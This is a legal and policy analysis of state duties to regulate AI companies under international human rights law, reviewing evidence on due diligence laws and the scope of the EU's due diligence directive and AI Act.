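In its climate opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice had to consider private conduct because private companies produce much of the world's greenhouse gas. It held that a state may be responsible if it fails to adopt the laws and regulations needed to limit emissions from private actors under its jurisdiction. The breach is the state's own failure to regulate. The Court called the due diligence standard stringent because the threat is grave, and said its requirements depend partly on each state's capabilities and the available science. Subedi believes the Court turned due diligence from a relatively soft principle into a powerful standard.

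The Court's reasoning about private actors is not specific to carbon emissions. If a state can be responsible for failing to regulate power stations, it can also be responsible for failing to regulate data centres or AI developers, provided that it had a duty to prevent the harm in question.

That condition makes the comparison difficult. For climate change, the Court could rely on several treaties and on a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. Customary law arises from the consistent practice of states and binds them without a treaty. The environmental duty would cover pollution from a data centre, but it does not obviously cover a biased ranking tool or an AI agent that breaks into foreign servers. Some governments accept a similar customary duty covering harmful cyber operations from their territory, but others do not. In 2015, a UN group of government experts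 listed it only as a voluntary norm.

The evidence on AI also differs from the evidence on climate change. Climate science has an established international panel, and most states have agreed on a limit for warming, but AI has no agreed threshold of danger. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence published a preliminary report in 2026. If its later reports identify particular dangers, states will find it harder to claim that they could not foresee them.

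The gaps in the climate opinion matter more for people in other countries than for people inside the home state. Human rights treaties already require the state to protect people in its own territory against companies, and the opinion adds authority to that existing duty.

### People harmed in other countries

AI companies can harm people far from their headquarters. A model on Californian servers may give dangerous medical advice to someone in Brazil, and a developer's deadlines may determine the working hours of data labellers in Kenya. Kenya has the clearest duty to protect the labellers because they work there. Whether the company's home state also owes these people anything is disputed.

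Under Principle 2 of the United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles, home states should make clear that they expect companies to respect human rights throughout their operations. The commentary states that human rights law does not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad, and does not generally prohibit it where there is a recognised basis for jurisdiction. It adds only that some treaty committees "recommend" that home states take steps.

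Two UN committees have since gone further. In General Comment 24 of 2017, the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights concluded that a state has obligations towards people abroad where it can influence their situation by controlling the activities of companies domiciled on its territory. It wants home states to require those companies to carry out due diligence on their subsidiaries and business partners, wherever they are. A state can be in breach if a violation was reasonably foreseeable, even if the state did not foresee it.

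The UN Human Rights Committee took a similar position on the right to life in paragraph 22 of General Comment 36. States must take measures to ensure that activities on their territory, including those of companies based there, are consistent with the right to life of people elsewhere. This duty covers activities that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable" impact on that right and take place at least partly on the state's territory or in another place under its jurisdiction.

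Medical advice from a server in California easily meets the condition about territory. The case is harder when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. The developer trained and published the model at home, but someone abroad may have removed its safeguards before using it to hurt people. The home state can argue that the impact was no longer direct. Claimants can answer that removing safeguards is foreseeable and that the home state could act only before publication.

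#### The American objection and the replies to it

The United States rejects duties of this kind under the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 2 obliges each state to ensure the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The American government reads "and" literally, so a person must meet both conditions, and a data labeller in Nairobi meets neither. It also points out that Eleanor Roosevelt, who represented the United States in the negotiations, proposed the reference to territory in 1950 so that states would not have to legislate for people in countries they occupied. The government repeated this position in its 2017 comments on the draft of General Comment 36 and added that the Committee's general comments do not bind states.

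The Human Rights Committee replies that the literal reading would let a state do to people abroad what it may not do to them at home. It has held since 1981 that a state's agents can violate the Covenant on foreign soil. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice agreed that the Covenant applies when a state exercises jurisdiction outside its territory. In 2010 the US State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, concluded in an internal memorandum that the strict territorial reading was not the best one, but the US government did not adopt his view. On the status of general comments, the Court said in 2010 that it gives great weight to the Committee's interpretation of the Covenant.

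These replies do not fully answer the question about companies, because they come mainly from cases of arrest, detention or occupation, in which a state had power over the person. The United States has power over a Californian developer but usually none over a person harmed abroad. Whether it owes that person a duty therefore depends on whether control over the source of the harm is enough to create one.

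International bodies disagree about whether a state has human rights duties to people abroad who are harmed by activities on its territory. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in 2017 that these people come under the state's jurisdiction if it had effective control over the activity and there is a causal link between the activity and the harm. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child took the same approach to greenhouse gases in 2021. The European Court of Human Rights rejected it in April 2024, when six young people from Portugal complained about the emissions of 32 other countries, because it feared that such a test would extend states' duties almost without limit. That concern applies strongly to AI, since a popular model may have users in nearly every country.

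Some governments also object that a home state interferes in other countries' affairs when it regulates conduct there. This objection is weaker against a duty that covers decisions made at headquarters, such as which labelling contractor to hire and at what price. The United States has prosecuted companies under a 1977 law for bribing foreign officials, so it can hardly argue that regulating its companies' conduct abroad is improper in principle, although it can still say that no treaty requires it to do so.

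People abroad have one way to avoid the argument about jurisdiction. Their own government can bring a claim against the home state under the rule in Trail Smelter if they suffer serious harm in their own country. That government would have to be willing to confront the United States or China, find a court that can hear the claim, and show that the rule covers more than pollution.

### What the United States and China have ratified

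Ratification is a state's formal consent to a treaty. A state that signs but does not ratify agrees only not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The two countries that Türk's letter singled out have each ratified a different one of the two main covenants.

| Right | Treaty | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, privacy | Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Ratified 1992 | Signed 1998, not ratified |
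| Health, work | Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | Signed 1977, not ratified | Ratified 2001 |
| Freedom from racial discrimination | Convention on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination | Ratified 1994, with a reservation on private conduct | Joined 1981 |
| Children's rights | Convention on the Rights of the Child | Signed 1995, not ratified | Ratified 1992 |

The United States must therefore protect people on its territory against foreseeable threats to life and invasions of privacy by AI companies. The right to life would be at issue if a chatbot encouraged suicidal users to harm themselves, and the right to privacy if a developer exposed private conversations. The United States has no general treaty duty to protect health or fair working conditions, so a data worker in Texas who develops a psychological illness from labelling violent images would probably have to rely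 on national law.

The convention against racial discrimination appears to give states the clearest duty to regulate AI companies, because it expressly requires them to end discrimination "by any persons, group or organization", which would include a company that ranks job applicants. But when the United States ratified the convention, it declined any obligation to regulate private conduct beyond what its constitution and laws already require. An advocate who cites the convention in support of a new American law on AI will have to address that reservation.

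China's position is nearly the reverse. It has treaty duties to protect its population's health and work, and the psychological harm to data workers clearly falls under them. Its statement on ratification limits the right to form trade unions to what Chinese law allows, which weakens one of the main ways those workers could defend themselves. China has no general treaty duty on privacy or life, though the Convention on the Rights of the Child protects both for children. Hong Kong is an exception because the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights still applies there, so the treaty duties that cover an AI company based in Hong Kong, such as SenseTime, differ from those that cover one in Beijing.

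In General Comment 24, the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights found that states have a positive duty to adopt a legal framework requiring companies to exercise human rights due diligence. This is the closest any UN treaty committee has come to Türk's central request. Of the two leading home states, the duty applies only to China, because the United States has not ratified the covenant that the committee oversees. The Human Rights Committee makes a looser demand of the United States, which is to adopt appropriate laws or other measures against threats to life.

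Individuals in these two countries can do little to enforce either covenant, because neither government lets them take complaints to the committees that monitor compliance. The United States also declared, when it ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, that its courts cannot apply it without a further law. The committees can question both governments when reviewing their records every few years, and publish what they find.

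Among the smaller home states, France, the United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea have ratified both covenants, so their governments can point to fewer gaps in their treaty obligations. The United Arab Emirates, which has built its own large models, has ratified neither.

### How much of the "particular obligation" is law

The obligation that Türk described combines several claims with different legal force.

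| Claim about home states | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| They must take reasonable steps to protect people at home from foreseeable harm by AI companies | Binding for the rights they have accepted | Ratified treaties, subject to reservations |
| They must investigate abuse at home and provide a remedy | Binding on the same terms | Ratified treaties |
| They must do more than other states because they host frontier developers | Contested as a separate duty, though greater capacity makes more action reasonable | Rulings on genocide and climate change |
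| They must protect people abroad from their companies | Contested | General Comments 24 and 36, against the American reading and the European Court's 2024 decision |
| They must impose human rights due diligence by law | Contested for parties to the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, otherwise policy | General Comment 24 |
| They must require incident reports and verify capabilities | Policy, though one way of meeting the duty to protect | Türk's letter |
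| China and the United States must align their rules | Policy | Türk's letter |

A measure that counts as policy can still matter in a legal dispute. Governments may choose their methods, but they must act when people on their territory face a foreseeable threat to a right the state has agreed to protect. A government that rejects incident reporting, verification and mandatory due diligence would have to identify the other measures it relies on and show that they work.

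## Whether to make due diligence a legal duty: the evidence

A government that wants AI companies to respect human rights can rely on voluntary commitments, require companies to report on what they do, or require them to carry out full due diligence. Researchers have studied all three, but almost all their work on laws concerns physical goods such as clothing and minerals. Much of it measures what companies publish, because that is easier to count than harm.

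The more reliable studies compare companies that a law covers with similar companies it doesn't. In a difference-in-differences study, researchers subtract the change in the uncovered group from the change in the covered group over the same years and attribute the remainder to the law. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

### What AI companies publish voluntarily

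The widest survey, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. Many of these companies use AI without developing it. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* covers 200 major technology companies, and Ranking Digital Rights' *The 2025 RDR Index* (2025) covers 14 of the largest digital platforms. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) grades 13 developers on their general openness, from training data to the effects of their models.

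| Benchmark | Main results |
|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | 7% report a human rights impact assessment for AI, 18% a data protection impact assessment; 72% report no AI impact assessment of any kind |
| World Benchmarking Alliance | 77 of 200 publish AI principles, and 41 include human rights in them; none shows a comprehensive human rights impact assessment of its AI systems |
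| Ranking Digital Rights | No platform scores above 50%; only Alphabet discloses any assessment of its targeted advertising |
| Wan and colleagues | Average score of 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024; IBM scores 95, xAI and Midjourney 14 |

These figures measure what companies disclose, which may be more or less than what they do. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO used a language model to search public documents, and analysts then checked at least a tenth of the sample. A practice counted only if the company had stated it explicitly, so a company that assessed a hiring tool but did not disclose the assessment would be among the 72 per cent. The two organisations warn in the report that a lack of disclosure does not prove that a company did nothing, but Thomson Reuters, the company behind the foundation, wrote in its own summary that these companies "conduct no AI impact assessments".

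Publication can also make a company look better than it is. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance, even companies that claimed to do proper assessments rarely disclosed which people or functions the assessments covered, or what they found. Only an assessment Microsoft commissioned of technology it licenses to law enforcement agencies came close to meeting the Alliance's criteria. Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether an assessment led anyone to change a product.

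Voluntary adoption of AI principles is slowing, which is discouraging for anyone who expects companies to improve by themselves. Of 200 technology companies, nine published AI principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 the year before, although most still had none. Adoption slowed even though investors were pressing for more. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) counts 64 investors, managing 11.3 trillion dollars, in a coalition that lobbies technology companies on ethical AI. X got rid of its human rights team and recorded the largest fall in the history of the Ranking Digital Rights index. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, the three Chinese platforms that the index had covered before, improved the most, and all three regularly assess how government rules affect free expression and privacy.

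The transparency index fell partly because Wan and colleagues introduced new indicators in 2025 and added companies such as xAI, which scored badly. But Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, and some companies stopped disclosing information they had given before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

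Law already influences some of this voluntary activity. Only 13 per cent of the companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO survey say they follow a recognised framework for governing AI. Of those, 53 per cent cite the EU's AI Act, and nearly half of the companies citing it operate outside the EU. This suggests that companies pay more attention to a binding law than to a voluntary framework, though a company can cite the Act without complying with it.

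### What European companies did before the law required it

The European Commission faced the same choice between guidance, reporting and a legal duty before it proposed its corporate sustainability directive. *Study on due diligence requirements through the supply chain* (Smit, Bright and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 334 businesses for the Commission. Just over a third said they carried out due diligence on all human rights and environmental impacts, and another third said they did so only in certain areas. Most businesses that did due diligence went no further than their direct suppliers, and far fewer examined how customers used their products. The businesses relied mainly on contract clauses, codes of conduct and audits.

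Companies that practise due diligence are probably more willing to answer such a survey, so the true proportions may have been lower. Even so, two-thirds practising some form of due diligence is far above the 7 per cent of companies that report a human rights assessment for AI. The two figures measure different things, since Smit and colleagues surveyed companies about all their activities, while the AI figure comes mostly from public documents about one technology.

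Smit and colleagues also interviewed companies and other interested parties, almost all of whom supported a general EU standard in principle, though they disagreed about liability and enforcement. By contrast, most industry associations that answered the survey opposed any new policy. Legislators who consult only a trade association about an AI bill may therefore hear more opposition than its members would express individually.

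### Reporting rules

A reporting rule makes a company disclose what it does but does not require it to do anything in particular. The United Kingdom's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on forced labour, but a company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps. An independent review for the British government estimated in 2019 that about 40 per cent of the companies covered were not complying at all. Australia passed a similar law in 2018. John McMillan, who reviewed it for the Australian government in 2023, found "no hard evidence" that it had yet brought meaningful change for people in modern slavery. Neither review used a comparison group.

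A 2022 study by Guoman She, an accounting researcher, examined California's supply chain transparency law, which covers large retailers and manufacturers. Compared with other companies, those under the law increased their due diligence, and their suppliers' human rights performance improved. The response was stronger where companies faced more outside pressure. *ESG Ratings and the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (Gerner-Beuerle, Gomtsian and Schuster, 2026) also cites research showing that EU companies began to respond to a 2014 directive on social and environmental reporting before it took effect.

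Reporting seems to work best when somebody reads the reports and can act on them. In AI, those readers may be business customers more than the public, since the three most open developers in the transparency index all sell mainly to companies. A rejected job applicant has no such influence over the developer of a ranking tool, because the employer chose the tool. A reporting rule would do little for the applicant unless a regulator or the employer acted on what the developer disclosed.

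#### Conflict minerals and withdrawal from poor countries

Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is the best-known reporting rule, and the one in which critics have found the most serious harm. It requires companies listed in the United States to find out whether any tin, tungsten, tantalum or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, and to report on their checks. Congress wanted to cut off money to armed groups that controlled mines. The rule does not prohibit purchases from the region, but from 2011 many buyers stopped buying there because that was easier than tracing the metal.

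Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea (2016) compared infant deaths in villages near the targeted mines with deaths elsewhere in eastern Congo. They concluded that the law had increased infant mortality near the mines by at least 143 per cent, probably because families lost the income that paid for health care. Parker and Bryce Vadheim (2017) found that looting of civilians increased and fighting shifted towards gold mines. Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt (2018) studied violence over a longer period, up to 2015. They estimated that the law increased battles by 44 per cent and looting by 51 per cent in territories with an average number of gold mines. Armed groups that could no longer tax tin mines turned to robbery or to gold, which is much easier to smuggle.

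Defenders of the rule point out that the Congolese government banned mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. The effects of that ban are hard to separate from those of the American law. The infant mortality study also covers the years when traceability schemes were still small, before companies filed their first reports in 2014. Bok Baik and colleagues (2024) found that conflict later fell in mining regions the law covered, and linked the fall to responsible buying.

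The argument about timing is weaker than it was. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no empirical evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and it associated the rule with a spread of violence around small gold mines. After a decade of reporting, the rule's main benefit is still disputed, while the evidence of early harm comes from several studies with comparison groups.

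Companies caused much of that harm by leaving suddenly. Unlike a rule about where a metal comes from, a due diligence law can require companies to try using their leverage before they leave, as the Guiding Principles recommend.

It is less clear whether broader laws also drive buyers away. Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan (2024), in *Due diligence*, reported that German clothing imports from countries such as Bangladesh and Pakistan fell by more than 20 per cent after Germany's supply chain law took effect in 2023. They work for the German Economic Institute, which employers' associations fund. They did not think weak German demand explained the fall, but European retailers were also cutting orders in 2023 to run down excess stock. A fair test would compare German imports with those of a neighbour without such a law. Their company survey is stronger evidence. More than one in eight companies had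 decided to buy or produce more in countries with high standards, as had 22 per cent of those the law affected directly or through a customer.

### Full legal duties

#### France

France has had a full due diligence duty for longer than any other country. Its 2017 duty of vigilance law covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. They must draw up and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to people and the environment, including in their supply chains, and can be sued if they fail to do so.

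Two difference-in-differences studies of the law reach opposite results, though both use ratings from the financial data supplier LSEG. *Civil liability for lead firms in GVCs* (Lafarre and Rombouts, 2026) found that human rights scores rose significantly, especially among companies that had started with low ones. Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues studied 141 listed French companies from 2010 to 2023 and found that overall environmental, social and governance scores were 12 to 16 per cent lower for companies under the law. Human rights scores also fell in most versions of their analysis. Ratings from a second supplier, S&P Global, gave broadly similar results.

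Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues suggest that companies used to write their policies to please ratings agencies, but after 2017 wrote them for judges and became more candid about risks. They do not conclude that companies behaved worse. The explanation is plausible, but the two groups were not following parallel trends before the law, so the result depends on a statistical correction. Scores for companies' treatment of their own employees also fell, although the researchers had expected little change there because labour law already protected those employees.

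The disagreement supports the objection that due diligence laws produce paperwork. Even Lafarre and Rombouts, who found improvement, think the improvement more likely reflects better procedures and disclosure than less harm. LSEG's category scores also rank companies against others in the same industry worldwide, so a French company's score can fall because a foreign rival published a better policy. Neither study can show whether workers at suppliers were safer.

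A legal minimum can also discourage companies from doing more. Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues point to India, where a law expects large companies to spend 2 per cent of their profits on social causes. Companies that had spent less increased their spending, while those that had spent more cut back towards the minimum. They think the French law avoids this because it demands "reasonable" measures and sets no figure. A statute that listed particular tests for AI models would risk the same effect as the Indian law, since a developer could run only those tests.

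#### Germany and Norway

Germany's law has applied since 2024 to companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country. In answer to a parliamentary question, the government said it had not systematically evaluated the law by July 2025 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Quantitative Ergebnisse der Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzgebung der Bundesregierung*, 2025). The government said that studies, media reports and feedback from companies and campaigners already showed positive effects, but gave no figures.

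Much of the favourable evidence comes from organisations that want to keep Germany's supply chain law. *The Impact of Due Diligence Legislation* (Schufft, 2026), written for the campaign group Germanwatch and the Catholic aid agency Misereor, draws on interviews with more than 20 experts from trade unions, companies and civil society. *‘Effective’ German supply chain law under threat from new proposals* (Singsit, 2026) lists three of the report's examples: truck drivers in Germany pursued wage claims, Turkish trade unions used the law to defend freedom of association, and German companies responded to environmental impacts linked to raw material extraction. The German development ministry, BMZ, describes a textile mill in Pakistan where an anonymous complaints system helped prevent sexual harassment.

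Twenty interviews cannot show how common such results are, and nobody knows what would have happened without the law. But unlike the French ratings, most of the examples concern people at work, and they suggest how a legal duty might reduce harm. A union that can tell a German buyer it is breaking German law is in a stronger position than one appealing to a code of conduct. Data labellers could use an AI law in the same way, provided they knew whose models they were working on.

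Norway's Transparency Act, in force since July 2022, extends to smaller companies, including those with as few as 50 employees if they also meet a financial threshold. It lets anyone ask a company in writing how it deals with harm to human rights, and the company normally has three weeks to answer. Evidence of the law's effects comes mostly from company surveys and the regulator's own checks, so it doesn't establish whether conditions at suppliers have improved.

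### What compliance costs

The French evidence gives little support to the claim that due diligence damages large companies' profits. In *The French duty of vigilance law*, Reinsberg and Steinert (2025) analysed 11,504 French firms and found no significant effect on the likelihood of making a profit or on what drives it. They compared companies just above and just below the size threshold, which are more alike than a multinational and a small firm (UZH News, *Ethical Supply Chains*). However, firms under the law became slightly less likely to make a profit in the years before it took effect. They may have been preparing for it, or their profitability may already have been following a different trend.

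Christian Durach and Yimin Wang compared 73 French companies with matched companies in eight other European countries between 2006 and 2023. According to ESCP Business School's *Concerns over the EU Supply Chain Act appear overstated*, costs rose in the first year and then fell, until the ratio of costs to sales was about 10 per cent lower than it would have been without the law. For a company whose costs were 80 per cent of sales, that would mean a fall to about 72 per cent. This is a remarkably large gain from a compliance law, and other changes in French business may account for some of it. The number of suppliers stayed roughly stable, which is evidence against the fear of mass withdrawal. Service companies gained less than manufacturers, and AI developers resemble service companies in this respect.

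These results do not cover small firms, because the French law does not apply to them. Smit and colleagues estimated the yearly cost of a general duty at about 0.14 per cent of revenue for small and medium-sized companies and 0.009 per cent for large ones. Both figures are low, but the smaller companies' share is about fifteen times as high. Exempting them helps only in part. Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan found that the German law affected many companies outside its formal scope, as suppliers or customers of those inside it. A start-up that sells an AI tool to a large bank could expect a questionnaire even if the law did not apply to the start-up.

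#### Innovation

None of these evaluations measured innovation, so the objection that due diligence would slow it remains largely untested. The closest evidence from software is about the EU's data protection regulation. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that about a third left after the regulation took effect in 2018, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the missing apps would have had few users, but Janßen and colleagues argue that some would have succeeded, because nobody can predict which apps will.

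That regulation applied to developers of every size and set detailed rules on personal data, so it is an imperfect guide to a duty on large AI companies. A frontier developer can easily pay for an assessment, but delay would be a larger burden in a market where a model may lead for only a few months. Some delay is intended, since a company that finds a severe risk should fix it before release. How long routine assessments would delay harmless products depends on how quickly companies learn to do them, and no published evaluation has measured that for AI.

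### How far the findings carry over to AI

The research applies most directly to the materials and labour that go into AI. A developer buys chips that contain tantalum and hires contractors who employ data labellers, so it shares a clothing brand's problems of long supply chains, poor information and suppliers in countries with weak labour inspection. The danger that buyers will withdraw may be greater for data work than for mining, because a company can move a labelling contract from Nairobi to another city in weeks, while tin has to be mined where the deposit is.

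The findings are a much weaker guide to what models do after release. A factory audit covers a known place and a fairly stable process, but a developer may update its model every few months, and thousands of customers may use it in ways the developer never foresaw. Companies in the Commission's study had little experience checking their customers, so the older laws offer few lessons about the part of the value chain where most harm from AI would occur.

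Conflict minerals research found that fighting moved to gold when other metals came under scrutiny, and a dangerous AI capability could likewise move from a regulated developer to an unregulated one. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* that if one company holds back a system, another may fill the gap. Most of them worked at Google, which has an interest in the argument, but the risk is a good reason for home states to coordinate their laws.

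Allison-Hope and colleagues also argue that a general duty to find and address risks will last longer than rules about particular technologies. They note that the EU drafted its AI Act before generative AI became prominent. They base this argument on professional experience, and no one has tested it by comparing the two kinds of law.

Direct evidence on AI is missing because the EU's directive does not yet apply to companies and the existing national laws were not written with AI models in mind. The Institute for Human Rights and Business says in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that there are also no widely accepted independent methods for checking whether AI companies meet rights standards. Without such methods, an evaluator would have to rely on counting policies and published assessments, as the French studies did.

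The case for a legal duty on AI companies therefore rests more on the poor record of voluntary disclosure than on proof that due diligence laws reduce harm. A government that adopts such a duty can avoid the uncertainty about the French law's effects by collecting data before the law starts, such as rejection rates for disabled applicants or the number of data labellers with psychological injuries. For smaller developers and deployers, it could phase the duty in by company size and compare companies on either side of the threshold. There are too few frontier developers for this comparison, so evaluators would have to follow each one over time, with access to its internal records.

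## Deciding which companies and activities the law covers

A government that mandates due diligence has to say which companies owe the duty and how much of their business they must examine. It can choose the companies in five main ways, and most laws combine two or more.

| Test | Catches | Misses | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees and turnover | Large companies with money for assessments and leverage over suppliers | Small firms with harmful products; developers that give models away; fast-growing firms in their early years | Sell through an independent reseller abroad, so that less revenue counts; use contractors in place of employees |
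| Training compute (the arithmetic operations that go into training a model) | Developers of the largest models, whatever they earn | Efficient models; harmful uses of small models; deployers | Train just below the limit, or train a small model on a larger one's output |
| Model capability | Dangerous models of any size | Harm that takes little capability, such as biased ranking | Test weakly, or choose tests that do not bring the ability out |
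| Sector or use | Small firms and deployers whose systems affect jobs, credit or benefits | General models with no fixed purpose; uses that nobody listed | Forbid the listed use in the contract but tolerate it; describe the tool as a mere aid |
| Every company, with effort scaled to size and severity | All of the above | Nobody on paper; in practice, firms that the regulator has no staff to check | Carry out a token assessment and call it proportionate |

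Employee numbers and turnover are the easiest criteria to apply, because company accounts already record both and a regulator can list the companies covered without examining any models. They are also the criteria least connected to harm, since a ranking tool from a firm of 60 people can reject as many applicants as one from a firm of 60,000.

### The EU's due diligence directive after its revision

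The EU's corporate sustainability due diligence directive uses employee numbers and turnover to determine which companies it covers. In its current form, *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2026) obliges those companies to identify and address harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations, their subsidiaries and part of their value chain. The EU adopted the directive in June 2024. An amendment in April 2025 only postponed it, but *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), of 24 February 2026, narrowed its substance before any company had to comply.

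| | 2024 version | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion |
| Non-EU companies | More than €450 million turnover in the EU | More than €1.5 billion in the EU |
| Start | In stages from July 2027 | 26 July 2029 for all; reporting for financial years from 2030 |
| Routine review of measures | Every year | Every five years, and after significant changes |
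| Highest possible fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% |
| Civil liability | EU-wide rule | Left to national law |
| Climate transition plan | Required | Dropped |

A company must meet the thresholds in two consecutive financial years, and a corporate group counts as a whole, so a developer cannot avoid the law by splitting into subsidiaries. Lower thresholds apply to companies that earn royalties from franchises or licences, but only where there is "a common identity, a common business concept" and uniform methods. These conditions fit a hotel chain but not a developer that licenses a model to a bank.

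The directive sets no minimum number of employees for non-EU companies. An American developer with €2 billion of sales in the EU is therefore covered however few people it employs, while a European developer with the same turnover and 1,500 staff is not. This difference matters more for AI companies than for clothing brands, because AI companies can earn a great deal with a small workforce.

The revision also changed how companies look for harm. They begin with a "scoping exercise" that identifies the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe, using only information that is reasonably available. As a rule, they do not ask business partners for information at this stage. They then assess those areas in depth, and may ask a partner for information only where necessary. If the partner has fewer than 5,000 employees, the company must first check whether it can reasonably get the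 information elsewhere. A developer could therefore pass over a data-labelling contractor at the first stage if no journalist or researcher has ever looked into that contractor.

Türk had objected to restrictions of this kind on 21 November 2025, while lawmakers were still negotiating. In OHCHR's *Türk says revised EU corporate sustainability rules must make sense* (2025), he warned that limiting what companies may ask their suppliers would make human rights risks harder to find. He also argued that if the directive conflicted with the Guiding Principles, companies could end up running two due diligence systems, one for EU law and one for international standards, at extra cost. The final text partly addresses his concerns, since companies must still look beyond their direct suppliers and set priorities by severity and likelihood. But it keeps limits on requests for information, and its high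 thresholds depart from the Principles, which apply to every company.

EU governments have less room to go further on their own. The European Union now bars them from adding to the core steps of general due diligence. It also lets countries with older laws, such as France and Germany, narrow the scope of those laws to match. Governments may still adopt stricter rules for "specific products, services or situations". The preamble mentions emerging risks as a reason for doing so, but it rules out national due diligence laws for "an entire sector". A national law on hiring software would probably survive a challenge, but one on the whole AI industry might not.

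### Why the directive mostly stops at the customer

A company must examine the part of its value chain called the "chain of activities". Upstream, this covers almost everything that goes into a product or service, from the extraction of raw materials to design and development, so an AI developer would have to consider cobalt mines, chip factories and data labellers. Downstream, it covers only partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company, and excludes what customers do with the product.

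This limit on downstream coverage matters little for clothing, where most of the harm happens before the shirt reaches the shop, but much of the harm from AI happens once the system is in use, such as when an employer rejects applicants or a police force identifies the wrong person. The downstream definition also refers to a "product" and not a service, so a developer that sells access to a model on its own servers may have no downstream chain. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BHRRC calls for the CSDDD to cover downstream impacts of technology* shows that campaigners raised the problem during the original negotiations.

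A claimant could try to get round the limit by relying on the developer's own operations, which the directive fully covers and which include designing and training the model. If the ranking tool marks down gaps in a work history because of how the developer built it, the discrimination arguably began in those operations. The directive's definition of stakeholders supports this reading, because it includes people whose rights a company's products and services could directly affect. The developer would reply that lawmakers excluded customers' conduct on purpose and that this argument would bring it back within the directive. No court can settle the point before the directive applies.

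The law can also reach AI developers through their large customers. A bank that meets the thresholds must examine its own operations, including its use of AI to judge loan applicants, and the companies that developed the AI tool are part of the bank's upstream supply chain.

To cover AI, a due diligence duty would therefore have to mention the use of products and services expressly, perhaps limited to uses that the developer intends or could reasonably foresee. Legislators who want this coverage should not copy the EU's definition of the chain.

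### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a product law. It covers the effects of the finished system, which the directive leaves out, but not child labour in cobalt mines or unpaid overtime by labellers. It applies to anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. A developer that keeps a powerful model for its own research could therefore argue that the Act does not cover it.

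#### Compute and capability

General-purpose models can do many different tasks. Under European Commission guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Since August 2025, the provider of such a model, normally its developer, has had to document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since August 2026.

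The Act places stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower figure. These providers must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission counts risks to fundamental rights and loss of control over a model among the systemic risks, so the category covers both of Türk's main concerns. But a risk is systemic only if it can spread on a large scale, so a flaw that sends a few people to prison might not qualify, even though it could come first under the Guiding Principles' test of severity.

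The law uses compute as a proxy for capability. The underlying test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a provider whose model exceeds the compute limit can argue that it is not dangerous, and the Commission can designate a model below the limit. Compute is a convenient proxy because a developer can estimate it before training starts but can test capabilities only once there is a model to test.

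Training compute is a weaker proxy for a model's capability when training is efficient. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of active parameters (the adjustable values the model uses for each word or word fragment) times the number of fragments in the training data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments for its V3 model of December 2024. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU limit, yet the model competed with leading American models of its time.

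Lawmakers have since written one rule based on what a system can readily do. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, bans systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems made for that purpose, and also those that lack adequate safeguards and for which such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A rule on other dangerous capabilities could likewise prohibit companies from releasing a system without adequate safeguards, while not treating the capability alone as an offence.

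#### High-risk uses and the fundamental rights assessment

The Act also lists high-risk uses, including hiring, education, credit, policing and migration. The developer of a tool that ranks job applicants must manage risks to fundamental rights, check its training data for bias and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. These rules apply regardless of a company's size.

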